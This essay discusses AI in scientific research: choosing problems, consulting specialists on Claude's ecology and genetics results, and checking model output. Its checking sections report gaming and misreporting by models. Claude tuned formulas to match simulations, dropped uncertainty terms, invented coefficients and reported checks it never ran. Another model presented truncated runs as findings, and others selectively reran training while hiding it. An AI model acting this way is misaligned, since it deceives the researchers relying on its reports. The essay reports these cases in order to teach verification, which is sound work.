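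Testing an idea in the laboratory is still expensive. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (*AI in Science*, 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25 percent said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, and Google sells AI, though its commercial interest is unlikely to explain the finding about backlogs.

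Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. This differs slightly from Schwartz's conclusion, since a laboratory with a long backlog may need more equipment and staff before it needs more taste. Until it gets them, somebody has to decide which hypotheses to test, and each mistake takes time that could have gone to testing another. A biologist in that position needs to forecast well and know what matters, while a theorist with cheap computing can get by with much less forecasting.

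### How scientists teach problem choice

Some scientists have tried to turn taste in problems into a method. The best-known attempt is *How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009) by Uri Alon, a systems biologist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. He plots each possible project by how feasible it is and how interesting, which he defines as how much it would add to knowledge. A scientist can rule out any project if another is both easier and more interesting. The choice among the rest depends on career stage. A beginner needs an easy problem and the confidence that comes from finishing it, while someone with years of secure funding can take on a hard one. Alon also asks new members of his group to spend their first three months reading, talking and planning before they commit to a problem.

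Schwartz's C-parameter calculation was a good problem because it was feasible and might reveal something about the foundations of quantum theory. But Schwartz, not a student, chose it. A second-year student whose adviser picks a safe project learns how to carry it out but gets no practice in choosing one.

Projects that were hard because of calculation or coding have suddenly become easier with models. Many projects now lie close together at the feasible end of Alon's chart, so scientists have to choose among them by interest. The positions also go out of date whenever a new model appears. A student who plotted ten projects in 2025 would have to move several of them today, probably because they had become easier rather than more interesting.

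Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer, teaches a course on problem choice at Stanford. *Problem choice and decision trees in science and engineering* (2024), which sets out the course's method, begins with the observation that scientists often spend days choosing a problem and years solving it. Students learn to compare ideas by their likelihood of success and their impact if they succeed, much as Alon does. They also list what has to be true for a project to work, and estimate how risky each assumption is and how soon they could test it. A project that rests on a doubtful assumption can still be a good choice if the student will find out within a month whether it holds, but it is a bad one if she won't find out until her fourth year.

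pracheeac thinks doctoral programmes give students far too little of this practice. The essay draws on a career at American research universities and is about the life sciences. Students there spend much of their first two years reading their way to the edge of a field, and then choose a problem only once or twice in about five years. The choice often takes the form of a grant proposal that the laboratory can reuse, so it tends to be safe. An examination is supposed to test their judgment, but almost nobody fails it. pracheeac would let AI speed up the reading and use the time for many small exercises in selection, including some outside the student's own topic. In each, the student would have to say which unknown matters most, and design a study that teaches something whatever the result.

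The proposal assumes, perhaps wrongly, that two years of reading mostly give students information. The reading may also teach them what researchers in a field find surprising, and a model's summary could leave that out. A reader of the essay who is new to research raised a more basic worry, that models cite papers that don't exist or attribute claims to real papers that don't contain them, and that a beginner can't tell. pracheeac offers no trial of the idea, only a comparison with Alpha School, an American school where children have AI lessons in the morning and do other work in the afternoon.

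Practice also improves judgment only if people find out when they were wrong, and in research that can take ten years. A teacher could shorten the wait by adapting the benchmark by Wen and colleagues. Students would see pairs of projects from five or ten years ago, with the results hidden, and predict which succeeded and which changed what others did next. They would get an answer within minutes and could compare themselves with a model. Experts scored 48.9 percent on the benchmark, which suggests that years in a field may not be enough to do this well and that there is room to improve. Such exercises would reward students for agreeing with what the field came to value, so they might do little to help students recognize an idea that the field was wrong to ignore.

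### Two projects compared: Medicare stars and the Voynich manuscript

Two BootLoops projects show how these criteria work. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, gives private insurers star ratings and pays bonuses to those with high ratings. Schwartz explains that the ratings depend on cut points, which divide a list of quality scores into groups. The cut points are supposed to make the scores in each group as close together as possible, measured by the sum of their squared distances from the group's average, but the calculation uses shortcuts that may miss the best division.

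Suppose four plans score 60, 70, 79 and 90, and we want to divide them into two groups. A common shortcut keeps joining the closest groups. It joins 70 and 79 first, then adds 60, which leaves 90 alone. The squared distances from each group's average then add up to about 181. Putting 60 with 70 and 79 with 90 reduces the total to 110.5, so the plan that scored 79 belongs in the upper group. A method published in 1958 always finds the division with the smallest total.

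The project is therefore very feasible. Its riskiest assumption is that Medicare publishes enough information for an outsider to repeat the calculation, which someone could check early. The result would be informative whether it confirmed the published cut points or showed where they differ from the optimum. Regulators and insurers will care a great deal if a shortcut causes many insurers to gain or lose bonuses, but hardly anyone will care if only a few plans move and no payments change. A student could therefore improve the project by making the number of affected plans, and the money involved, its main question from the start.

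The famous Voynich manuscript is written in an unknown script on early fifteenth-century parchment, and people have been proposing solutions for over a hundred years. Schwartz's approach turns a proposed reading into a probability model, which a program fits to some of the pages and tests on the others. If the reading fails on the other pages, that counts against it only if the test can recognise real text of the same kind in disguise. The researcher therefore has to disguise some known text and check that the test detects it. This is a good design by Fischbach's standards, because the researcher can check the riskiest assumption before working on the manuscript.

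The question itself is weaker. Nobody can list every possible reading, so the method can exclude particular proposals but can't show that one of the remaining ones is right. A pass is also hard to interpret, because a meaningless text produced by a regular procedure might be predictable from page to page too. Excluding a reading matters only if serious scholars believe it, and much of the interest in the manuscript comes from the public. The accompanying paper's title, *How the Voynich Manuscript was written*, promises much more than excluding a few readings. A student who wanted to work on the question would do better to test one proposal that has real supporters.

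On these criteria, the Medicare project is the better choice for a beginner, although a model that tends to suggest famous debates would probably pick the Voynich manuscript. That judgment could change if the official rules specify the shortcut itself rather than the best division, because a difference between the two would then be interesting but not an error. Someone who works on the ratings could probably settle this in a single email.

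## Working with experts when the problem lies in another field

Schwartz sent several emails of that kind over the summer, because outside physics he couldn't tell which of Claude's results mattered. Two of the resulting consultations, about tropical trees and human mutations, show what a specialist can add.

### Hubbell's forest lottery

Ecologists have long asked why a tropical forest contains so many tree species, a few of them common and most of them rare. The usual answer is that species differ, so that one grows quickly in the gaps left by fallen trees, for example, while another survives in deep shade. In 2001 Stephen Hubbell proposed ignoring these differences. In his neutral theory, every tree has the same chance of dying and of reproducing, whatever its species, so the mix of species changes only by luck.

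In the simplest version, a plot always holds J trees. One tree dies at random, and the offspring of another random tree takes its place. A species with n trees gains one if the dead tree belonged to a different species, which has probability (J − n)/J, and the parent belongs to this one, which has probability n/(J − 1). It loses one with probability n/J × (J − n)/(J − 1). The two products are equal, so no species has an advantage, and each species' numbers drift up and down. Hubbell also let some replacements arrive as immigrants from the surrounding region, because otherwise a single species would eventually take over the plot.

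*The Shape of Individual Fitness Distributions and the Dynamics of Ecological Communities* (2026) explains that neutrality means species have equal rates of birth and death per tree, and that individual trees can vary a lot without violating it. But two species with the same average trait may still not be equivalent if individuals vary more in one than in the other. An outsider who compared only the averages could easily call a forest neutral when it wasn't.

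Chance alone changes a forest slowly. Suppose a plot holds 200,000 trees, and over time 200,000 trees die and are replaced. By chance alone, a species that started with 200 trees will typically have gained or lost about 20, or 10 percent. A species that started with 20,000 will typically have gained or lost about 190, or 1 percent. If common species rise and fall much more than that, something other than chance must be helping or harming them.

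### Etienne's formula and Barro Colorado Island

In 2005 the ecologist Rampal Etienne published a formula for testing neutral theory against real tree counts. It gives the probability of finding exactly the observed number of trees of each species in a plot if the theory is true. The formula has two unknowns, one for the diversity of the surrounding region and one for the amount of immigration. Researchers estimate them by finding the values that make the observed counts most probable.

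Every tree in the plot descends from an immigrant, and the difficulty is that the counts don't show which trees share one. Suppose two trees have a 1 in 10 chance of descending from the same immigrant, which would make them the same species. Suppose also that two separate immigrants have a 1 in 5 chance of being the same species. The probability that the two trees match is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28. With more trees, there are many more possible histories. A species with 100 trees could descend from any number of immigrants between 1 and 100, so three species with 100, 50 and 10 trees allow 100 × 50 × 10, or 50,000, combinations.

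Etienne's formula groups these combinations by the total number of immigrants, so they don't have to be listed one by one. But it needs a coefficient for every possible total, and in a large plot the coefficients are enormous numbers that a computer has to combine without losing precision. Ecologists had programs that could do this for samples of thousands of trees. Zinner reports that the computation was too demanding at a larger scale, though ecologists had other ways to investigate the theory. In the BootLoops paper, Schwartz notes that the probability obeys an exact recurrence, a rule for calculating it from the probabilities for smaller counts, but that ecologists usually estimate it by random simulation.

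Claude found the formula when Schwartz prompted it to look for problems outside physics, and applied it to Barro Colorado Island in the Panama Canal, where researchers have counted the same trees repeatedly. *Resolving non-neutrality across scales in a hyperdiverse tropical forest* (Zgaga, Villegas and colleagues, 2026) uses eight of these censuses, taken between 1982 and 2015. Etienne's formula describes a plot at one moment, but measuring the speed of change requires counts from at least two. Claude's calculation indicated that the mix of species changes 4.5 times faster than neutral theory allows.

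### What O'Dwyer knew

Schwartz was excited and took the result to James O'Dwyer, a professor of plant biology and an expert on neutral theory. O'Dwyer was impressed by the computation but said the result would probably "be met with a shrug by many ecologists". They had already concluded from less precise observations that a lottery couldn't change as fast as a real forest does. The figure of 4.5 made that conclusion more exact without explaining what was changing the forest.

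He then suggested using the same calculation in another way, by subtracting the neutral prediction from the data and studying what remained. The remainder should show the effects of selection, competition and differences between species. Suppose that for species of a certain population size, chance alone would produce changes between censuses with a standard deviation of 20 trees, and the actual standard deviation is 50. The variances of independent causes add up, so the other causes have a variance of 50² − 20² = 2,100, or a standard deviation of about 46 trees. An ecologist can then ask what the species that gained the most trees have in common. The accuracy of the neutral calculation also matters more than before, because any error in it ends up in the remainder, along with counting mistakes and the effects of unusual weather.

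Schwartz and O'Dwyer then built a minimal model of trees' life histories with Claude. DeepTech reports that the model fits the measurements closely and that the two are trying to extend it to other monitored forests around the world. Schwartz joked that he had been reduced to operating Claude and translating its formulas for O'Dwyer.

O'Dwyer knew what his colleagues had already concluded, and he knew what a neutral prediction is useful for when nobody expects it to be true. Ecologists have written about both, and Claude had probably learned from some of what they wrote. But it didn't mention either when it reported its result, and Schwartz didn't know enough to ask. If he had asked Claude what ecologists already believed about the speed of change on the island, he might have got half of O'Dwyer's answer within a minute. Nobody seems to have tried this, so it is unclear how much of an expert's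 contribution is knowledge the model lacks and how much is knowledge it has but wasn't asked for.

O'Dwyer's prediction of a shrug is plausible, given other work on the same forest. Zgaga and colleagues set out to resolve the forest's non-neutrality at different scales, which is a question for people who already accept that it isn't neutral. They had to restrict their analysis to the 100 species most abundant in 1995, partly because rare species leave most sampling units empty. An outsider could easily miss this restriction and mistake a finding about common trees for one about the whole forest.

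### Michael Desai and pairs of mutations

The genetics project began with a 1992 formula for how natural selection affects rare mutations. Geneticists take chromosomes from many people and count how many mutations appear on one chromosome, how many on two, and so on. They call these counts the site-frequency spectrum. Harmful mutations tend to stay rare, so the spectrum gives information about how harmful mutations are. Ordinary computer arithmetic fails on the formula when selection is strong and the sample is large. Claude solved the formula exactly and applied it to gnomAD, the largest public database of human genetic variation, which covers the protein-coding DNA of about 730,000 people.

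Claude was enthusiastic about the result, but Schwartz was unsure. He wrote to three biologists and eventually recruited Michael Desai, a Harvard colleague and professor of evolutionary biology and physics. Desai also approved of the mathematics but thought the original question had limited scientific value. He suggested studying pairs of neighbouring mutations on the same chromosome instead.

Pairs of mutations contain information that the spectrum leaves out. For example, in one group of four chromosomes, two carry both mutation A and mutation B, and two carry neither. In another group of four, one carries both, one only A, one only B and one neither. In each group, A and B each appear on two chromosomes, so the spectrum is the same, but only in the first group do the mutations always occur together.

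Two processes can separate neighbouring mutations. In crossing over, paired chromosomes swap everything beyond a certain point while the body makes eggs or sperm. In gene conversion, a cell repairs a break in one chromosome by copying a short stretch from the partner chromosome over the damaged one. This can add or remove one mutation while leaving another, a few hundred letters of DNA away, unchanged. Crossing over rarely occurs between mutations this close together, so gene conversion can matter far more for them than for distant pairs.

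Desai's question required different data because gnomAD mostly publishes totals, which don't show which mutations occur together on a chromosome. The new analysis used the genomes of 113 Gambians from the 1000 Genomes Project and covered 5.7 billion pairs of nearby mutations. Claude also had to bring in new tools, including methods mathematicians use to prove inequalities by computer. According to DeepTech, gene conversion can explain about 95 percent of the pairs' deviation from the standard model of ancestry.

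That is 95 percent of the deviation, not of the pairs. If the standard model predicted a correlation of 0.60 between neighbours at some distance and the data showed 0.50, adding gene conversion would bring the prediction down to 0.505. The 5.7 billion pairs are also much weaker evidence than that many independent observations would be, because they come from 113 people and neighbouring mutations share much of their history.

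DeepTech says the finding is important because almost all classical analyses of linked mutations, whether they reconstruct ancient populations or locate disease genes, have completely ignored gene conversion. This is probably too strong, since by 2001 geneticists had already proposed gene conversion to explain why close neighbours in human DNA are less tightly linked than expected. The size of the effect would be new, if it holds up. A Dutch news article, WATTBA's *Natuurkundige laat AI rekenmethodes tussen vakgebieden uitwisselen*, more cautiously describes indications of a process that many analyses overlook. Even a very good fit doesn't prove the cause, since errors in reading DNA and mutations that arise in clusters can also disturb the pattern between close neighbours.

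Schwartz and Desai still wrote up the first calculation as a separate paper, and Schwartz suggests using its exact values to find where the standard genetics programs stop being accurate. Biologists may learn little about selection from the calculation, but it could be quite useful to the people who maintain those programs.

### How to consult a specialist

Schwartz went to both specialists with a finished calculation. It had taken him little effort because Claude had done the work, but Desai's answer would have been painful for a student who had spent a year on it. A sensible compromise is to have the model run the calculation on just enough of the data to show that the method works, and to ask a specialist before going further.

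It is better to start by asking the specialist what people in the field already believe the answer is than by asking whether the result is correct. If Schwartz had asked O'Dwyer and Desai whether the result was correct, both would have found little wrong with the mathematics, and Schwartz would have learned nothing about the result's value. Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle* that researchers new to a field may not know which questions to ask. An open question also helps with this problem, because it lets the specialist supply what the newcomer doesn't know is missing.

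Next, the scientist needs to find out what result would change a colleague's mind. In the forest study, ecologists already expected real change to be faster than neutral change, so a ratio of 2 or 9 would have interested them no more than 4.5 did. Only a ratio close to 1 would have surprised them. Schwartz could have worked this out with O'Dwyer before Claude computed anything. The question about the remainder is better because ecologists disagree about the answer, so several possible results would surprise some of them.

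The researchers then have to turn the new question into a calculation, which may need different data, and show the new result to a specialist again. It makes sense to include a specialist who didn't help reframe the question, because the one who did now has a stake in the answer.

Some of a specialist's knowledge is about the data itself. 张 (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, describes a molecular geneticist at Stanford who gave the AI system Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows. Kosmos initially ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After the geneticist corrected this, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed before. This example doesn't involve Schwartz, and the correction was much smaller than O'Dwyer's or Desai's because it only required knowing what the column meant.

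Schwartz's economics project with Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro builds part of this guidance into its procedure. Each extension of a published article must fit that article's goals and assumptions, so the system starts from a question that at least some economists thought worth publishing on, although the extension itself may still be dull.

### How strong is the evidence?

Schwartz reports what O'Dwyer and Desai thought of the first results, and his account is fairly easy to believe, as are his complaints about Claude. It is less certain that the redirected projects are better science. The people who say so helped to produce them, and the projects are among the 36 manuscripts still being verified. Schwartz also doesn't compare projects that had an expert with similar ones that didn't, and he describes no case in which an expert's advice led nowhere. Specialists can be too attached to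 their field's current questions, and they may well dismiss a result they should care about.

The BootLoops papers could provide a rough comparison between work done with and without expert co-authors. Schwartz wrote some with specialists, including two on evolutionary trees with the biologists Scott Edwards and Paul Lewis. Lewis had helped develop one of the random-sampling methods that the exact calculation is meant to improve on, so he should know where such methods go wrong. Schwartz is the sole author of the papers on clinical trials, Medicare's star ratings, the American ozone standard, disputed authorship and the Voynich manuscript, though he may have had advice on these too. In a few years it should be possible to see which group contains more errors and which one specialists use. The comparison would still be unfair, because experts are more likely to join projects that already look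 promising.

So far, outside commenters have discussed the general idea more than particular results. WATTBA reports that Georgia Channing of the AI company Hugging Face told *Science* that physicists rarely spend months reading linguistics in search of methods. Ecologists and geneticists still have to decide whether the connections Claude found are useful. It would be a good sign if an ecologist outside the project used the tree model on another forest.

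Specialists may not need a go-between like Schwartz. 张 reports that microbiologists at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system of several cooperating agents, how bacteria of different species exchange DNA. They gave it only published material and withheld their own unpublished results. In about two days it reached essentially the same explanation they had reached through years of experiments. No one had to redirect the question, because people in the field had chosen it. BootLoops is free, and Schwartz intends it to be easy to use even for people who don't fully understand how its programs work. An ecologist could therefore start from a question that matters in ecology and let Claude look for the method. Deep knowledge of ecology would then become more valuable, while a physicist would be less valuable as a go-between.

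### Depth, breadth and practice

These cases suggest that a young scientist should still learn one field thoroughly. Claude already has broad knowledge of many fields, while O'Dwyer and Desai were useful because they had spent years following the arguments in one. Desai's physics background probably also helped, since he could judge both the mathematics and its use in biology.

The most valuable knowledge of a field may come from observation rather than theory. Mammola (2026), in *Will AI inadvertently push a natural history renaissance?*, argues that AI is automating coding and statistical modelling in ecology, making expert observation the scarce resource. He predicts that naturalists and field ecologists will be in demand again if institutions act. The forest study fits this prediction in one respect, since Claude could compare the censuses only because people had returned to the same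 forest for more than 30 years to identify and measure trees.

A scientist needs to know much less about the other fields, but more than Schwartz did at first. WATTBA reports that he made Claude explain its results until he believed them. This is a weak test in an unfamiliar field, because someone who knows no objections is easy to convince. Before contacting O'Dwyer, a physicist could have learned what neutral theory claims, how researchers collected the data and what ecologists have argued about in the last few years. That might take a week of reading, and it would have made the shrug easier to predict.

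Students could practise making such predictions. Before meeting a specialist, a student would write down what she thinks people in the field believe, whether the result will surprise them and what the specialist will want to know next. Afterwards she would compare her notes with what the specialist said. If she expected the specialist to be excited and he was indifferent, she would have learned something specific about the field within an hour.

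She would also have to get a reply. Schwartz is a Harvard professor and still wrote to three biologists before he found his collaborator. An unknown student would have a harder time, especially if specialists start receiving many AI-generated results from strangers. Her best chance is probably a short message that states the result in the field's terms and asks one question the specialist can answer in a few minutes.

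## Checking the model's results

O'Dwyer and Desai could go straight to asking how important the work was because they found little wrong with the mathematics. The C-parameter paper of December 2025 had much worse problems. By 22 December, Claude had produced a professional-looking draft with plausible equations and plots that matched Schwartz's expectations. When Schwartz read it properly, he kept finding things that Claude had adjusted, assumed or made up.

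### The errors in the C-parameter drafts

Claude compared its formulas with EVENT2, an old program that simulates collisions between electrons and positrons, and the curves agreed very well. But Schwartz found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for its mistakes. In the equations, he noticed a term containing ln 3 that seemed off, and when he pressed Claude about it, Claude replied that it had been "masking the problem". He could not have seen this from the plot. If a formula gives 8 where the simulation gives 10, multiplying by 1.25 makes them agree at that point, whatever caused the gap. To spot the stray term, Schwartz had to know roughly which constants belonged in the formula.

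Claude did worse with the uncertainty band, which particle physicists draw around a predicted curve to show how far the corrections they left out could move it. Schwartz asked for the standard band, with contributions from the initial high-energy collision, from the jets (narrow sprays of particles) and from low-energy radiation. Claude dropped the collision's contribution as too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

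In a hypothetical example, if the contributions are 6, 3 and 2 percent and independent, they combine to √(36 + 9 + 4), or 7 percent. Without the first, the band shrinks to 3.6 percent, and a measurement 5 percent from the prediction seems to contradict a theory that it is compatible with. Schwartz had to know how physicists construct the band to catch this, because a narrow, smooth band looks like good work. The corrected plot, which he got after many more checks, looks similar to the faked one.

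Catching the invented coefficients took less knowledge of physics. Schwartz asked Claude to confirm that its formulas gave the ordinary results in the appropriate limit. Claude kept producing "verification" documents with coefficients that weren't in the paper, and justified them by citing a standard consistency condition. Anyone could have found them by patiently comparing these documents with the paper line by line. The paper's formulas also often differed from those in Claude's notes, and Claude found these mismatches itself when Schwartz told it to go through the files one at a time.

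Claude also reported checks that it hadn't done. The paper needed a formula for how an extra low-energy particle changes C. The draft had this change proportional to the particle's energy, with no derivation. Schwartz thought the set-up looked wrong and told Claude to start from scratch. Claude then found that the change is proportional to the square of the particle's momentum out of the plane of the other three particles. Claude had used phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" to skip steps, so Schwartz later banned them in its standing instructions and told it to show the calculation or admit that it didn't know. He says that such instructions help a little, but not enough.

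The most serious error was at the very beginning, in the paper's central formula. This factorization formula splits the prediction into separate parts for the initial collision, the jets and the low-energy radiation, so that physicists can calculate each part alone. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system, and the part for the jets was wrong. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the mistake at first too. It took him hours of work to be sure of it. He then told Claude to derive a new jet function from first principles, and it did.

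To find this error, he had to know that the copied formula didn't apply here, which takes some understanding of the physics behind it. Unfortunately, his essay doesn't explain how he found the error. A student would find that explanation more useful than any of the others.

### Limits, arbitrary scales and simulations

Claude didn't know which tests would expose its mistakes, so Schwartz guided it through the standard ones in his field. Each test revealed bugs in the equations or the code.

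One test is to expand the resummed formula, which adds up infinitely many corrections, and check that its first few terms match the ones physicists have calculated in the ordinary way. In a simplified case, the ordinary calculation gives 1 − aL², where a is the strength of the force and L is the large logarithm. The resummed formula is e^(−aL²), which expands to 1 − aL² + a²L⁴/2 and so on, so the first two terms match. If Claude had written e^(−2aL²), the expansion would start with 1 − 2aL² and the error would be obvious. But the test only covers terms that somebody has already calculated, and the later ones could still be wrong.

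A formula can also pass a test for a bad reason. Claude's program once multiplied the old answer by a factor that was supposed to contain all the new physics. Setting that factor to 1 gave the old answer back, as the test required, but it would have done so whatever the factor contained. After hours of debugging, Claude admitted this, saying "I cheated!" Scientists can guard against tests like this by breaking the formula on purpose and seeing whether the test fails.

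Another test is whether the result is independent of arbitrary scales. When physicists split a calculation into a high-energy part and a low-energy part, they have to choose the energy at which to split it, and the final result can't depend on that choice. Similarly, if you measure a mountain by adding the height from sea level to a camp and the height from the camp to the summit, the total can't depend on where the camp is.

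For example, let the high-energy part be ln(100/μ) and the low-energy part ln(μ/1), where μ is the dividing energy. Their sum is ln(100), or 4.605, whatever the value of μ. If the low-energy part is mistakenly made 10 percent too large, the sum becomes 4.835 at μ = 10 and 4.996 at μ = 50. The result now depends on μ, so there must be a mistake. The test doesn't show which part contains the mistake, and it misses any mistake that doesn't involve μ.

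In a real calculation the cancellation is imperfect, because the physicist includes only some of the corrections. The leftover dependence on the scales gives a rough idea of how large the missing corrections are, so physicists vary the scales to get the uncertainty band. When Claude dropped the largest variation, it removed some of the best evidence about how accurate the prediction was.

Comparing a formula with a simulation is useful because the two can go wrong in different ways. But the comparison stops being a test once someone has tuned the formula to match the simulation. The BootLoops programs therefore test a formula only at points that Schwartz describes as having "entered no stage of the derivation". The same precaution would work with simulated collisions. A researcher could keep part of the simulation's output in a folder that the model can't read, and compare it with the formula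 only at the end.

### When three models agree

Schwartz also had other models check the work. He told Claude to write out every calculation in much more detail than the paper contained, and gave these calculations to GPT and Gemini. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude couldn't. Schwartz took agreement among all three as a good indication that a step was correct.

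Even so, he found a few places where all three had missed terms. None of them seemed able to apply a convention called MS-bar correctly. Calculations in quantum field theory produce infinite terms, which physicists remove in a systematic way. MS-bar also removes certain constants that accompany the infinities, including ln(4π). The models couldn't remove the ln(4π), which is about 2.53 and far too large to ignore.

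Checking a result with three models helps much less if they share a cause of error. Suppose each model misses 20 percent of mistakes. If they fail independently, all three miss the same mistake 0.8 percent of the time. But if half of those failures happen because every model makes the same mistake, perhaps because textbooks are confusing about it, all three miss it about 10 percent of the time, and adding a fourth model would hardly help.

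Letting the checker see the answer first is probably also a mistake. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) describes 17 experiments by Sumer Vaid with 20,111 agents from six leading models. When coding agents saw a cheating solution that had been accepted, 94 percent copied it. This is a reason to have the second model derive the step itself before it sees the first model's version, although copying a cheat isn't the same as overlooking an error in physics.

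Checking a result with a different method is usually better than checking it with a different model. One model did the nine-loop calculation by two routes, and their agreement was still strong evidence because a mistake in one route was unlikely to produce the same wrong numbers in the other. Schwartz's three models all read the same derivation, so a wrong idea in it could mislead all of them.

### Muller's recurrence

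Checking a result by repeating the calculation can fail even in plain arithmetic. Schwartz shows this with Muller's recurrence, a test sequence that starts with 2 and −4. Each new term is 111, minus 1130 divided by the previous term, plus 3000 divided by the product of the previous two. The third term is therefore 111 + 282.5 − 375, or 18.5. The next ones are about 9.38, 7.80 and 7.15, and the sequence settles towards 6. If we count the starting 2 as term 0, term 100 is 6.0000000161, but a computer that keeps 16 digits gets 100.

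The computer goes wrong because, with slightly different starting values, the same rule produces a sequence that approaches 100, and any rounding error mixes in a little of that sequence. The mixed-in part grows relative to the true sequence by a factor of 100/6, or about 17, at every step. The calculation therefore loses about 1.2 digits per step, or 16 digits after about 13 steps.

Repeating the calculation with more digits doesn't always expose the error. With 50 digits the answer is still 100, because the calculation uses up those digits after about 41 steps. The two runs therefore agree on a wrong answer. A hundred steps use up about 122 digits, so only a computer that keeps more than that gets close to the correct answer, 6. With 300 digits the answer is right, but nothing in ordinary output distinguishes it from the wrong ones.

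Ball arithmetic tracks the error by storing each number as a ball with a midpoint and a radius. Every operation returns a ball wide enough to contain all possible results. For example, 2 ± 0.1 times 3 ± 0.1 can be anything from 5.51 to 6.51, so the resulting ball covers that range. In Muller's recurrence with 16 or 50 digits, the balls grow until the program has to divide by one that contains zero. The quotient could then be any size, so the radius becomes infinite. The program still gives a midpoint of 100, but none of its digits are certain. With 300 digits, it gives the correct value with a radius of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴⁶.

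Schwartz used Baller, the BootLoops routine for this kind of arithmetic, to compute 16 digits of the hundredth term. Baller raised its working precision from 30 digits to 240 and returned 6.0000000160995649. When it withholds an answer, it reports which test failed. A program that can withhold an answer is a real improvement, because in December Claude usually wrote "verified" whether or not it had checked anything.

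### What exact answers and machine-checked proofs leave open

Ball arithmetic guarantees the answer only for the calculation it is given, so more precision can't reveal a mistake in the input. If someone copies the second starting value of Muller's recurrence as 4 instead of −4, the hundredth term of the resulting sequence really is almost exactly 100, and Baller would certify that value to any number of digits.

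A mistaken rule can also make a result wrong, even when the arithmetic is exact. American law limits ozone in outdoor air to 70 parts per billion, and regulators drop the digits after the decimal point in a site's three-year figure rather than rounding it, so a site at 70.9 complies. A program that rounded to 71 would wrongly fail the site. When BootLoops recomputes published numbers, it uses a separate category for those it can reproduce only by assuming a convention the publication never stated.

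The model of the world may be wrong too. In the simplest case, the exact fractions that BootLoops computes for family trees of four species assume that every change from one DNA letter to another is equally likely. Some changes are more common in real DNA, so the fractions could still favour the wrong tree. The exact formula for rare mutations was correct, but Desai told Schwartz that the question it answered wasn't very interesting.

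The program itself can have bugs. Schwartz worries in particular about searches that are supposed to cover every case but silently skip some. One protection is to know in advance how long the full list must be. For example, there are 36 ways to place two cut points among ten different scores, so a list of 35 is incomplete. Another protection is to hide a made-up solution in the search space and confirm that the program finds it.

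Machine-checked proofs have similar strengths and limits. When a proof is written in the language Lean, a computer checks that every step follows from the definitions and the steps before it. This check is stronger than agreement to thirty digits, which Schwartz says is not a proof. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports on a proof by OpenAI's AI about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the modern theory of forces between particles. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, but the 1,147-page written proof had not been released.

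Lean checks that each step of such a proof is valid, so people don't need to. They still have to read the definitions and the final statement, because Lean can verify a theorem that differs slightly from the intended one. This takes much less time than reading 1,147 pages, but only someone who understands the theory can do it. People may also want to read the written version to learn why the theorem is true.

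### Which faults remain in current models

The December errors came from Claude Opus 4.5, and models have improved a lot since then. In October Schwartz wrote that everyone notices they make fewer mistakes. Mollick (2026) used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. This helps users, but they are also losing the easy mistakes that used to be a sign of an unreliable draft.

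Tests by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, give a better idea of what remains. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

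One failure in that study closely resembles the December project. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The arithmetic was correct, so to catch the error a reader would have had to ask why so many runs came back empty and look at a few of them.

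Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In the October study, Hong and colleagues had found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that require judgment. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble designing feasible experiments.

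These standards come from one organisation and partly reflect its house style. But the pattern matters for checking, because clearly defined work is also the easiest to test. A researcher can run a model's code on a case with a known answer, but to see that an experiment is badly designed, she has to think about what it was supposed to measure.

In the summer, models were also still making their results look better than they were. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to invent a better way of training language models. When they struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol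 left its reruns out of its write-up.

Even a useless method can look good if someone runs it many times and reports only the best run. If it has a 1 in 20 chance of looking good in a single run, the chance that at least one of 20 runs looks good is 64 percent. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how far this selective reporting was deliberate. Either way, the checker needs to count every run, including those the write-up omits.

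Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a researcher who runs hundreds of tasks will probably still see some cheating.

Other faults have faded more in some kinds of work than in others. In December, Schwartz had to tell Claude where to move the labels on a plot. By October, Epoch had dropped basic charts from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on the first try, but the same model produced a cluttered graphic when asked to convey a message in Epoch's style. The nine-loop run suggests that losing direction is also less of a problem, at least when there is a clear recipe. Nobody seems to have repeated the C-parameter project with a current model, which would be the most direct way to find out whether the copied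 formula would still go unnoticed.

### An order of checks for students

Schwartz spent days on minor mistakes before finding that the central formula was wrong, and Claude then had to recalculate what depended on it. A student could save time by checking the central formula first.

1. Before the run, write down what the answer should look like, including its sign, its rough size and its value in one case that you can work out by hand. Put some of the comparison data where the model can't read it.
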